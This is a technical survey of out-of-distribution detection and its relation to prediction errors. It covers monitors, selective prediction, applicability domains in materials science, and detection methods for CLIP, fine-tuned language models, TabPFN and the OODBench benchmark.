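On ImageNet, the learned rule seems to gain 0.098 over VarRatio, but the gain falls to 0.025 when the whole outlier dataset is new. A small part of the rule did transfer, which qualifies what Li and colleagues found about directions.

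The 0.989 comes from a linear rule fitted with examples of the outliers, much like the oracle of Li and colleagues. The features of an ImageNet network therefore contain nearly enough information to pick out most of these datasets when examples are available. A user whose outliers always come from one known source could use such a rule.

Lee and Kang traced most of the loss in performance on unseen datasets to information about which training class an outlier resembles. Photographs of plants, for instance, might all fall near a few flower classes, and a rule can learn to flag whatever falls there. That works for more photographs of plants but fails for textures. To test this, they gave a linear rule the list of an input's distances to every class. They either kept the list in a fixed order, so the rule could respond to a particular class, or sorted it by size, which keeps the numbers but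 hides which class each belongs to. When the rule was moved to an unseen dataset, its AUROC fell by 0.083 on ImageNet and 0.168 on CIFAR-100 with the fixed order, and by 0.031 and 0.068 with the sorted list.

A formula predicts the loss for a linear rule. Let $\Delta_t$ be the step from the average ID input to the average input in outlier dataset $t$, measured as in the Mahalanobis distance, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between that step and the average step for the other outlier datasets. A rule fitted on dataset $t$ separates it from the ID data by $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ standard deviations, and one fitted on the others manages only $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$. The loss is therefore

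$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If the step has a length of 3, a rule fitted and tested on the same dataset has an AUROC of 0.983. On the ImageNet networks, the cosine averaged 0.418 for inputs that reveal the class, which would lower the AUROC on an unseen dataset to 0.81. For inputs that hide the class, the cosine averaged 0.910, and the AUROC would be 0.97. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the losses predicted by the formula had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the actual losses.

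The size of the fitted model mattered much less. Lee and Kang replaced a 13-parameter rule with neural networks of up to 540,000 parameters, all using the same 13 numbers as input. The result improved on familiar outlier datasets and fell by only 0.003 on unseen ones. Adding more outlier datasets to the fitting reduced the loss, which was still shrinking when they ran out of datasets, so a much more varied collection of outliers might transfer better.

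## 2018 to 2026: whether outlying inputs are the ones predicted wrongly

Benchmarks such as OpenOOD score detectors on how well they recognise inputs from sources other than the training data, but a hospital mainly wants to know which diagnoses are wrong. An input can be an inlier or an outlier, and its prediction can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. Suppose a predictor's results for 1,000 new patients are as follows.

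| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inliers | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Outliers | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose also that a detector flags exactly the 100 outliers, so its AUROC for outliers is 1. Outliers are twice as likely as inliers to get a wrong diagnosis (20% against 10%), so a flag is some evidence of an error. But the detector flags only 20 of the 110 wrong diagnoses, and the other 80 inputs it flags are diagnosed correctly. Its AUROC for errors is 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

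Better outlier detection can't catch the other 90 errors, because those patients resemble the training set. Some may have readings that fit two diseases equally well, and others may be ambiguous inliers like the sunlit tank, whose type and brightness were each familiar. Even if all 100 outliers had diseases missing from the training data, so that every flag was correct, the detector would catch only 100 of the 190 errors.

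### Making errors the target

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Joris Guérin and three colleagues, argues that people should judge a monitor by how many of the predictor's errors it catches. A monitor is a program that screens a predictor's inputs or answers while the predictor is in use. The paper defines a predictor's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and calls detecting all other inputs "out-of-model-scope detection". Two networks trained on the same data will have different scopes, even though the same inputs are out-of-distribution for both.

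Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. They used two networks for each pairing, which made 54 tests.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels, and counted how many of each network's errors it would catch. When the OOD images came from new classes, so that every prediction on them was an error, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. With altered and adversarial images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

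The 93% depends heavily on how common the new classes are. Suppose a network gets 92% of ordinary images right. With equal numbers of ordinary and new-class images, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of every 108 errors, or 93%. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, the same detector catches about 11% of errors, because most errors are then on ordinary images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, the maximum softmax probability and energy. The rankings for OOD inputs and for errors differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images, caught clearly the largest share of errors but had no similarly clear lead in catching OOD images. For the other five, the paper used the test data to choose the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. Nobody could do that in practice,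 so their results show what they could achieve with a well-chosen threshold.

They also noticed that a monitor fitted to the whole training set learns to accept images that the network gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to lie far from the rest of their class, which made the boxes much larger. Leaving misclassified images out when fitting Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its flags that were correct stayed at about 68%.

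Later work on monitors also distinguishes outlying inputs from wrongly predicted ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts misclassified images as the ones to reject, whatever their source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on cameras that help aircraft land, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

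*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines "out-of-model-scope" differently from Guérin. An input is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the features that its answers have been shown to depend on. A program can check this during a landing, whereas checking Guérin's definition requires knowing the right answer. But this is another proxy for correctness, because a network can represent those features and still give a wrong answer.

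Monitors are also limited in how well they can detect errors. If a monitor caught every error of a yes-or-no predictor and raised no false alarms, reversing the flagged answers would make the predictor perfect. No real monitor is that good, so users have to decide how many correct answers they are willing to give up to avoid wrong ones.

### Abstaining on the least trusted inputs

Selective prediction puts this exchange into numbers. The predictor $f$ comes with a trust score $g$, and answers only when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

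$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the score threshold for answering lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if wrong predictions tend to score lower than correct ones.

The ten test inputs used earlier to explain AUROC had outlier scores from 1 to 10, and the predictor was wrong on those scored 2, 6 and 9. The score detected OOD inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.875. The table shows the risk when the predictor answers the lowest-scoring inputs first. For comparison, it includes an invented confidence score that ranks the three errors sixth, ninth and tenth from most to least trusted, and a perfect ranking that puts them last.

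| Inputs answered | Outlier score | Confidence score | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 of 10 | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Average over all ten levels | 28% | 10% | 6% |

The average risk in the last row is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Abstaining at random would give an average risk of 30%, so the outlier score is hardly better than that.

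### Confidence scores across kinds of failure

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) used AURC to compare scores from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. The paper preferred AURC to the AUROC for errors because some methods change the classifier itself. A method that makes the classifier worse can get a higher AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot, but AURC also takes the loss of accuracy into account.

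The study covered six image collections, including photographs from wildlife cameras and slides of lymph-node tissue. It tested ordinary images, unfamiliar types of known classes, images corrupted in fifteen ways at five strengths, and new classes. In the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, so that those mistakes would not obscure the result.

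The table gives AURC as a percentage for two scores on a Vision Transformer. The network was trained on CIFAR-100 in every row except the last.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar types of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
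| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Wildlife cameras, new classes | 26.7% | 36.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better in only two of these seven tests, both with new classes. Across the study, no method consistently beat scores based on the top softmax probability, either from one run or averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Scores designed for OOD detection did best mainly when the new classes were very unlike the old ones. One likely reason the Mahalanobis distance was not better more often is that many mistakes on known classes come from confusing two of them, and the distance to the nearest class does not show whether a second class is almost as near.

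Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had made the softmax score perform worse. When a network is very confident, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds many probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the Vision Transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Earlier comparisons that used very confident networks may therefore have made newer scores look better than they were. Like Jaeger and colleagues, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found in a 2025 analysis that simple probability scores were best at detecting a network's own mistakes.

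### Evidence that sparse regions bring more errors

Distance from the training data can still help predict errors. Sheridan's group had already found that drug-activity models make larger errors on molecules unlike those in their training set, and more recent studies have found similar links elsewhere.

*Reliability evaluation of individual predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2024) built on data coverage. A coverage rule accepts an input if enough training examples lie within a fixed distance, much like Knorr and Ng's rule for outliers. It accepts the input whether those neighbours all have one label or are evenly split between two. Shahbazi and Asudeh therefore compute two probabilities.

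The first, $P_o$, measures lack of representation. Let $r$ be the share of training examples whose $k$-th neighbour is no farther away than the new input's. The user supplies an estimate of the share of outliers in the training data, $c$, and its uncertainty, $\sigma$. Then

$$P_o=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-(1-c)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the paper's example there are ten training records, $k$ is 2, $c$ is 20% and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The new input's second neighbour is farther away than that of nine of the ten records, so $r$ is 0.9 and $P_o$ is $\Phi(1)$, or 0.84.

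The second probability, $P_u$, measures disagreement among the $k$ neighbours. With two classes, it is the entropy of their labels in bits. The strong warning is the product $P_oP_u$, and the weak one is $P_o+P_u-P_oP_u$, the probability of at least one problem if the two problems are independent. If the two neighbours in the example have the same label, $P_u$ is 0, so the strong warning is 0 and the weak one is 0.84. If their labels differ, $P_u$ is 1, so the strong warning is 0.84 and the weak one is 1.

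Shahbazi and Asudeh tested these measures on predictions of incomes, house prices, diamond prices and land elevation, among others. On the income data, the correlation between either measure and accuracy was −0.88. On the three data sets with numerical predictions, the measures' correlation with squared error ranged from 0.70 to 0.91.

These correlations are between averages, because Shahbazi and Asudeh grouped inputs into ranges of the warning score. If ten equal groups had error rates that rose in even steps from 10% to 20%, the correlation between group score and error rate would be exactly 1, but the correlation between an individual input's score and whether its prediction is wrong would be only 0.09. The results are good evidence that errors become more common as the warning score rises, but much weaker evidence about any single prediction. Some of the effect also comes from disagreement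 among labels, which does not make an input an outlier. On artificial data spread evenly over the space, where almost nothing was poorly represented, the weak warning was still correlated with errors.

*Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar idea on patients with multiple sclerosis at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. A random forest predicted whether a patient's disability would worsen past a certain level. All 193 training patients were diagnosed within 500 days of onset, while 165 of the 202 test patients were diagnosed later. The delay was not an input to either the forest or the detector.

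The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it. It flagged any patient whose record it reconstructed worse than every training record, which was 140 of the 202 test patients. The flagged patients had a median delay of 1,476 days, compared with 870 for the accepted patients, so the flags were related to the delay through the other variables. The forest was considerably more accurate on the 62 accepted patients than on the full test set.

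That is encouraging, but it meant withholding predictions from 69% of the patients. At least 25 of the accepted patients had long delays too, since only 37 patients in the test set had short ones. The detector flagged 56 of 65 rural patients and all five patients who were not white, but only 58 of 108 patients from towns. Peracchio and colleagues suggest using such differences to look for unfairness. A clinic that withheld predictions from flagged patients would give rural patients and those who were not white the least help from the model.

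In materials science, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, define a model's domain partly by its measured error. They estimate the density of the training data, hold back groups of materials that are increasingly unlike the rest, and find the level of dissimilarity at which the average error becomes unacceptable. They average the errors over groups because a single prediction far from the data can be accurate by luck. Predictions for materials in low-density regions generally had larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates.

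*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used this method to search for materials from which electrons are unusually easy or hard to remove. It put candidates outside the domain last in line for computationally demanding follow-up calculations. This is a sensible way to use an imperfect warning, because a good candidate flagged by mistake is delayed but not ruled out.

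### Outliers that a predictor handles well

Some predictors are very accurate on inputs that a detector flags as outliers. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to recognise ten kinds of military vehicle in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added, then tested them on the same kind of simulated images without noise and on real radar images. The detector measured each image's distance to the nearest training image in feature space, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training. For one of the networks, the paper's percentages give the following counts.

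| Test images | Inlier, right | Inlier, wrong | Outlier, right | Outlier, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no noise | 449 | 5 | 875 | 16 |
| Real | 716 | 223 | 212 | 194 |

The detector flagged two thirds of the clean simulated images, yet the network classified 98% of the flagged ones correctly. Removing the noise had made the images unlike the training data but no harder to recognise. Rainey and colleagues call such inputs "in-task", meaning that the model can still perform its task on them. The detector flagged far fewer of the real images, although the network classified them much less accurately.

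Rainey and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can't stand in for a measure of performance. This is clearly true when comparing one set of images with another, but within the set of real images, outliers were more likely to be predicted wrongly. The network got 48% of the outliers and 24% of the inliers wrong, and the other three networks they examined closely also did worse on outliers. Across all 50 networks they trained, the share of inliers correlated significantly with accuracy for only one of four image sets, the real images taken from the usual angle.

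Materials scientists have found that many tests they considered out-of-distribution are easy. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) created more than 700 such tests. For each one, they removed every material with a certain element or crystal symmetry from the training data, then had models predict properties of the removed materials. They mostly analyzed predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

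They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the mean. When one element at a time was left out of the training data, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a simpler model made of decision trees did so in 68%. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a typical error of 22% of the standard deviation, compared with 6% for ALIGNN's score of 0.996 on ordinary test materials, so a test could count as "easy" even if the missing element made predictions worse.

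To explain the results, Li and colleagues distinguish materials that are statistically OOD, because some attribute has a different distribution, from those that are representationally OOD, because they lie outside the training data in the model's features. They reduced the features to two dimensions and estimated the density of the training data in that space.

| Materials left out of training | Share in well-covered regions | Result |
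|---|---|---|
| Those with magnesium | 76% | Much lower $R^2$ for the other 24% |
| Those with oxygen | 13% | $R^2$ above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Those with five or more elements | 92% | Good overall |

The density estimate tracked errors well for groups of materials but imperfectly for individual ones. The tests that models failed mostly involved hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose chemistry differs too much from that of other elements. More training data didn't fix this. When the training set contained no hydrogen, enlarging it from 10,000 materials to a million made the error on hydrogen compounds about five times larger. As the model learned more about materials without hydrogen, its predictions for hydrogen compounds rose further above the true values.

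The best model for ordinary materials was not always the best for the hard cases. A random forest had the largest average error of five models on ordinary materials in the main database, but ranked first or second on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) cautions that performing well on ordinary molecules does not guarantee performing well under every kind of shift.

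Real extrapolation can still be very hard. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026), models trained on alloys from a 2018 database predicted the energies of alloys added by 2021. The training energies reached 1.575 electronvolts per atom, and the test energies reached 4.416. One standard model had a typical error of 0.24 within the training range and 2.26 beyond it. However, this test separates alloys by energy, the value being predicted, which isn't known beforehand. An outlier test would have to identify the difficult alloys from their inputs.

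### When distance limits the error

These mixed results make sense in light of what it takes for distance to limit error. Let $g(x)$ be the correct answer at $x$ and $f(x)$ the prediction. Let $x_i$ be the nearest training example, at a distance $d$, and let $e_i$ be the predictor's error there. If the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the prediction by at most $M$, then

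$$|f(x)-g(x)|\;\le\;|f(x)-f(x_i)|+|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|+|g(x_i)-g(x)|\;\le\; e_i+(L+M)\,d$$

With $L$ and $M$ both 1 and a training error of 0.1, the error is at most 0.5 at a distance of 0.2 and at most 4.1 at a distance of 2. These are upper limits, so a distant input may still be predicted well.

The limit is useful only if $L$ is small, which requires a smooth target without activity cliffs. Class labels are never smooth at the boundary between two classes, where inputs can be arbitrarily close and still have different labels. The predictor must be smooth too, and adversarial images show that neural networks often aren't.

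Distance must also be measured in the right features. Irrelevant features make everything look far away. In the version of the tank example with 98 irrelevant features, ordinary photographs were about 14 apart, so with the same $L$ and $M$ the limit would be about 28 even for a familiar tank. Missing features can make different things look close together. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave cats and dogs nearly the same features, so a dog could be very close to a training example with a different correct label. The materials models did well with most missing elements partly because their inputs described each element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, which placed a missing element near similar ones. A language model that read each element's symbol as a separate word did worse than the other models in most of the missing-element tests.

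Finally, the relationship between inputs and answers must stay the same after training. Even if a record from the miscalibrated blood-test machine is identical to a training example, so that $d$ is zero, the prediction can be wrong by any amount.

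## 2021 to 2026: models whose training data is vast or unknown

Developers train large language models on much of the web, and many do not publish what they used. Without the training data, a user such as a hospital can't compute an input's distance to its nearest neighbour in that data, or its Mahalanobis distance from the data as a whole. Even if the user had the data, most ordinary text would have a close match among the billions of documents.

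"Relative to the training data" is also ambiguous for such a model, because there are four possible reference sets. The first is the broad data the model initially learns from, in a stage called pretraining. The second is the smaller set used if someone fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training for a particular job. The other two come from the user's prompt, which may name the possible answers and may include solved examples, called the context.

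Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model on English emails from private and business customers. The prompt lists three categories (cards, loans and transfers) and includes twenty emails sorted into them, all from private customers.

| New email | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Class names | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company asks about a loan | inlier | inlier | inlier | outlier |
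| A customer reports a lost card in Welsh | inlier | outlier | inlier | outlier |
| A customer asks about tomorrow's weather | inlier | outlier | outlier | outlier |

Only the weather question is certain to get a wrong answer, because none of the three categories fits it. The model may well sort the Welsh email correctly if it learned Welsh in pretraining.

### Comparing an image with class names

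OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, having trained it on a large collection of images and their captions. CLIP converts images and text into vectors in the same space, placing an image close to text that describes it. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) describes the basic way to use CLIP to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

1. Put each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of the dog" and compute the phrase's vector.
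2. Compute the image's vector and its cosine similarity to each phrase, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way.
3. Apply the softmax to the similarities, and flag the image if the largest probability is below a threshold.

With a temperature added, this is ODIN's score without the perturbation, using similarities in place of logits.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) calls this maximum concept matching and explains that the softmax helps because a foreign image tends to be about equally similar to every class name, even when its largest similarity is as high as a familiar image's. The invented figures below use a temperature of 0.01.

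| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.997 |
| A hedgehog | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

In this setting, *NegRefine* (2025) defines an image as in-distribution if it belongs to one of the listed classes. The definition does not depend on the training data. CLIP may have learned from thousands of hedgehog images, but an image of a hedgehog is still out-of-distribution if "hedgehog" is not on the list.

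The score therefore depends on how people write the list. If it included both "sofa" and "couch", an ordinary sofa might be equally similar to both and score about 0.5, below the hedgehog.

The list may also have no good match for an image, in which case the softmax gives the highest probability to the closest wrong name. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) trains a text generator to suggest extra labels for each image. If it suggests "hedgehog", with a similarity of 0.31, that label receives 97% of the probability, which shows that the image belongs to none of the listed classes.

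The extra labels have to describe something. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tried labels made by putting "the opposite of" before each class name. The AUROC was 0.719 with CIFAR-10's class names and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution images, and 0.614 with the two datasets swapped.

An image can contain both listed and unlisted objects, like the picture of the flying fox in front of the oranges. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds scores from parts of the image to the score for the whole, which lets users decide whether such an image should count as in-distribution.

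Even if one of these methods accepts an image, CLIP can assign it the wrong class from the list, for example because few of CLIP's training images resembled it.

### The ratio between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model

When the fine-tuning data are the reference set, a likelihood ratio is available at little extra cost. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare the probability of a text under the pretrained model, $p_\theta$, with its probability under the fine-tuned one, $p_{\theta'}$:

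$$S(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

A high value suggests an outlier. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over words:

$$\log S(x)=\sum_t \big[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\theta'}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big]$$

A word adds nothing to the score if fine-tuning left its probability unchanged. What both models learned about grammar and common phrases therefore cancels out, as the background did in the ratios for image models.

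Length also matters less. Every extra word lowers a text's probability, so likelihood alone favours short texts. For example, a model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts may assign a higher likelihood to one sentence from a film review than to a whole newsgroup post.

| | Words | Log probability, pretrained | Log probability, fine-tuned | log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup post | 200 | −600 | −500 | −100 |
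| Review sentence | 20 | −80 | −84 | 4 |

Both models assign the post a lower likelihood than the review, so likelihood alone makes the post look like the outlier. The likelihood ratio correctly identifies the review as the outlier, because fine-tuning made the post more probable and the review slightly less probable.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

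| In-distribution text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of voice command (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests of no known kind | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary company email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
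| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The newsgroup tests are easy. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) had already reached near-perfect scores on out-of-domain text by measuring distances in a pretrained model's features, without fine-tuning. Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis method, which uses the class labels, reached 0.982 on CLINC150, well above the ratio.

The last row shows what the ratio assumes about outliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can beat the ratio of the outliers' true density to the inliers' true density. Using the pretrained model for the outliers' density assumes that outliers will be ordinary human language. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so their messages are unlikely under both the pretrained model and the inlier model, and the ratio loses much of the evidence that they are outliers. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a second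 model on spam and used it in place of the pretrained one, the AUROC rose to 1.000.

Short texts are also difficult because they contain few words from which a difference can accumulate. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, the ratio separated mathematics questions from questions about encyclopedia articles with an AUROC of only 0.214. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question first, then scored the answer. This often helps because such a model can give very strange answers to questions outside its subject. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated 60% of 50 states and answered 30.

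Scoring the answer alone raised the AUROC to 0.638, and scoring the answer given the question raised it to 0.739. For a model fine-tuned on law, scoring the answer alone gave 0.908 against the same encyclopedia questions. Scoring the answer given the question, the better method for the previous model, gave 0.392, which is worse than chance.

Even when the ratio is high, the pretrained model might answer the nuclear question easily, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide which of the two models should reply. But neither model provides a test of whether a text resembles the pretraining data. If a text is unlike anything in that data, both models assign it a low probability, and the ratio could take any value.

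### Examples in the prompt

TabPFN and similar models for tables take labelled rows as part of their input and predict the label of a new row without further training. The user can then see the whole reference set and change it.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, consider a marketplace that sorts listings into product categories. A detector should accept a new seller's listing in a known category, which is covariate shift, but reject a listing in a category missing from the context, which is semantic shift. Both listings are unlike the context, so a detector can confuse them. On the gesture phase table, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.76 for an unknown class, and 0.51 for known classes from new sources. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to reject known classes from new sources before it rejected the unknown class.

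Their method, context-calibrated detection (CCD), uses the context to find out how new sellers normally look.

1. Divide the context by seller into up to five groups. Remove one group, score its listings against the remaining context, and repeat for each group. This shows how known categories from new sellers score.
2. Repeat this with random groups, which usually leave some of each seller's listings in the context. This shows how familiar sellers score.
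3. For a new listing, measure three kinds of distance from the context. Find the rank of each among the scores from step 1, and convert the rank to a position on the standard normal curve.
4. Combine the three distances. Each has a weight proportional to $1-2|\hat S-\tfrac12|$, where $\hat S$ is the probability that a score from step 1 exceeds one from step 2.
5. Add the model's lack of confidence, converted in the same way.

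If $v$ is the combined distance and $u_c$ the converted lack of confidence, the final score is

$$s=\frac{v+a\,u_c}{1+a}$$

The weight $a$ is the share of listings in step 1 that the model still classified with more than 90% confidence. If no listings from new sellers exceed that threshold, $a$ is zero and the score depends only on distance.

Suppose a listing's distance is larger than 98% of those for familiar sellers but only 60% of those for removed sellers. The distance is then 2.05 standard deviations above the middle for familiar sellers, which makes the listing look like an outlier, but only 0.25 above the middle for removed sellers.

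Wu and colleagues tested this on 14 tabular datasets, leaving a class out of the context to serve as the unknown class. The table compares AUROCs when the ordinary test rows come from a random split, which usually includes familiar sources, with AUROCs when they come only from new sources.

| Detector | Random split | New sources only |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.676 | 0.566 |
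| LOF | 0.740 | 0.665 |
| OUTFORMER | 0.748 | 0.682 |
| Nearest neighbours, tuned | 0.752 | 0.744 |
| Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's features | 0.856 | 0.736 |
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 |

CCD's lead was significant over 14 of the 16 other detectors, but not over the Mahalanobis distance in the table ($p = 0.059$). Its results varied a lot. On its worst table, the AUROC was 0.488, slightly below chance. When a different class served as the unknown one, its average AUROC fell to 0.689, compared with 0.641 for nearest neighbours.

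The method also assumes that future sellers differ from current ones about as much as current ones differ from each other. A marketplace that expands into another country could break that assumption. CCD deliberately accepts unfamiliar rows from known classes. The model may misclassify some of these rows, so CCD alone is not enough to catch errors.

### How OODBench labels images as out-of-distribution

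None of these methods uses the pretraining data as the reference set. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to do so in *OODBench* for models that answer questions about images, including some whose training data nobody outside the company that built them has seen.

They argue that training concentrates on the main objects in a picture, so an object should count as out-of-distribution if it is peripheral to the scene or has an unusual form, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. To find such objects, they use CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each category name fits an image with labelled contents. A model flags a pair of image and category if the score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher. Pairs that both models flag form the hard set, and people check a sample.

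The second condition is very broad. If an image contains five kinds of object, at most one can have the highest score, so the rule as written flags at least four of them. It also requires knowing what is in the image, so it works for building a benchmark but not for screening new images.

The benchmark contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a book. Across the benchmark's four image collections, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% on ordinary pairs to 65.1% on the hard set, and Gemini's fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. These are older models, so their scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. But the argument that the pairs are out-of-distribution doesn't depend on the models' age.

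First, Lin and colleagues chose 50 models whose training data they could inspect and included images from COCO, a large photograph collection. They applied their rule to COCO's training images and looked up every caption, question or description of each image in a model's training data. If the category flagged for an image appeared in any of this text, they counted that image and category as an overlap. A model passed if the upper 95% confidence limit on its overlap rate was at most 5%. Of the 50 models, 49 passed, but only 27 passed when the threshold was 2%.

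Second, they found that flagged pairs from the training images were statistically similar to flagged pairs from COCO's validation images, which the benchmark uses. Third, they inferred that the pairs were also out-of-distribution for GPT-4o and Gemini, because accuracy fell about as much for these models as for two open models.

The first step fails because a low rate doesn't show that a pair comes from a different distribution than the training data. New photographs drawn from the same distribution would have no overlap with it. A pair also counts as unseen if no caption of a living-room photograph mentions the book on the shelf, even though the model trained on that photograph and on many others containing books. The 50 models aren't independent evidence, since 13 of them are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5.

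The third step is weaker still, because accuracy can fall for other reasons. The best evidence of this is in the paper itself. For comparison, Lin and colleagues used an object detector to pick difficult COCO examples, which they regard as in-distribution.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | OODBench hard set | Difficult in-distribution examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 89.9% | 74.5% | 56.7% |
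| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.9% | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 92.8% | 65.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini | 91.9% | 66.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 70.5% | 82.5% |

Across the nine models in this comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 18.8 percentage points on OODBench's pairs and 19.2 points on the in-distribution examples. Because the two falls are nearly equal, the size of the fall doesn't show which examples are out-of-distribution.

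Lin and colleagues reply that the two sets differ in kind. Performance drops vary less from model to model on OODBench than on the difficult examples, and only 206 (4%) of OODBench's 5,079 hard COCO pairs are also among those examples. The paper misprints this share as 0.04%. But two selection methods can find different kinds of difficulty within a single distribution.

The size of the fall also depends on the prompt. Prompting Gemini to work step by step shrank the gap between ordinary pairs and the hard set from 27.6 points to 20.9, with the same training data and images.

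OODBench is still useful as a test of whether models notice peripheral and unusual objects. Its results also show that examples on which two image-text models do badly tend to be difficult for other models.

### Whether broad training makes the category obsolete

According to Lin and colleagues, a boundary based on unseen categories is ill-defined for models trained on open-ended data. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) also drops the fixed list of known classes and examines which concepts a particular model has trouble recognising. This is close to Guérin's idea of a model's scope, and it makes "out-of-distribution" describe the model's performance more than its data.

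Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) defend the older category in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. They write that large models "remain fundamentally bounded by their training data" and can be confidently wrong about rare cases and new domains, so detection is still needed to decide when a person should step in. *What Remains OOD?* provides some support, as it found widespread difficulty with such concepts among 37 image-text models and variants.

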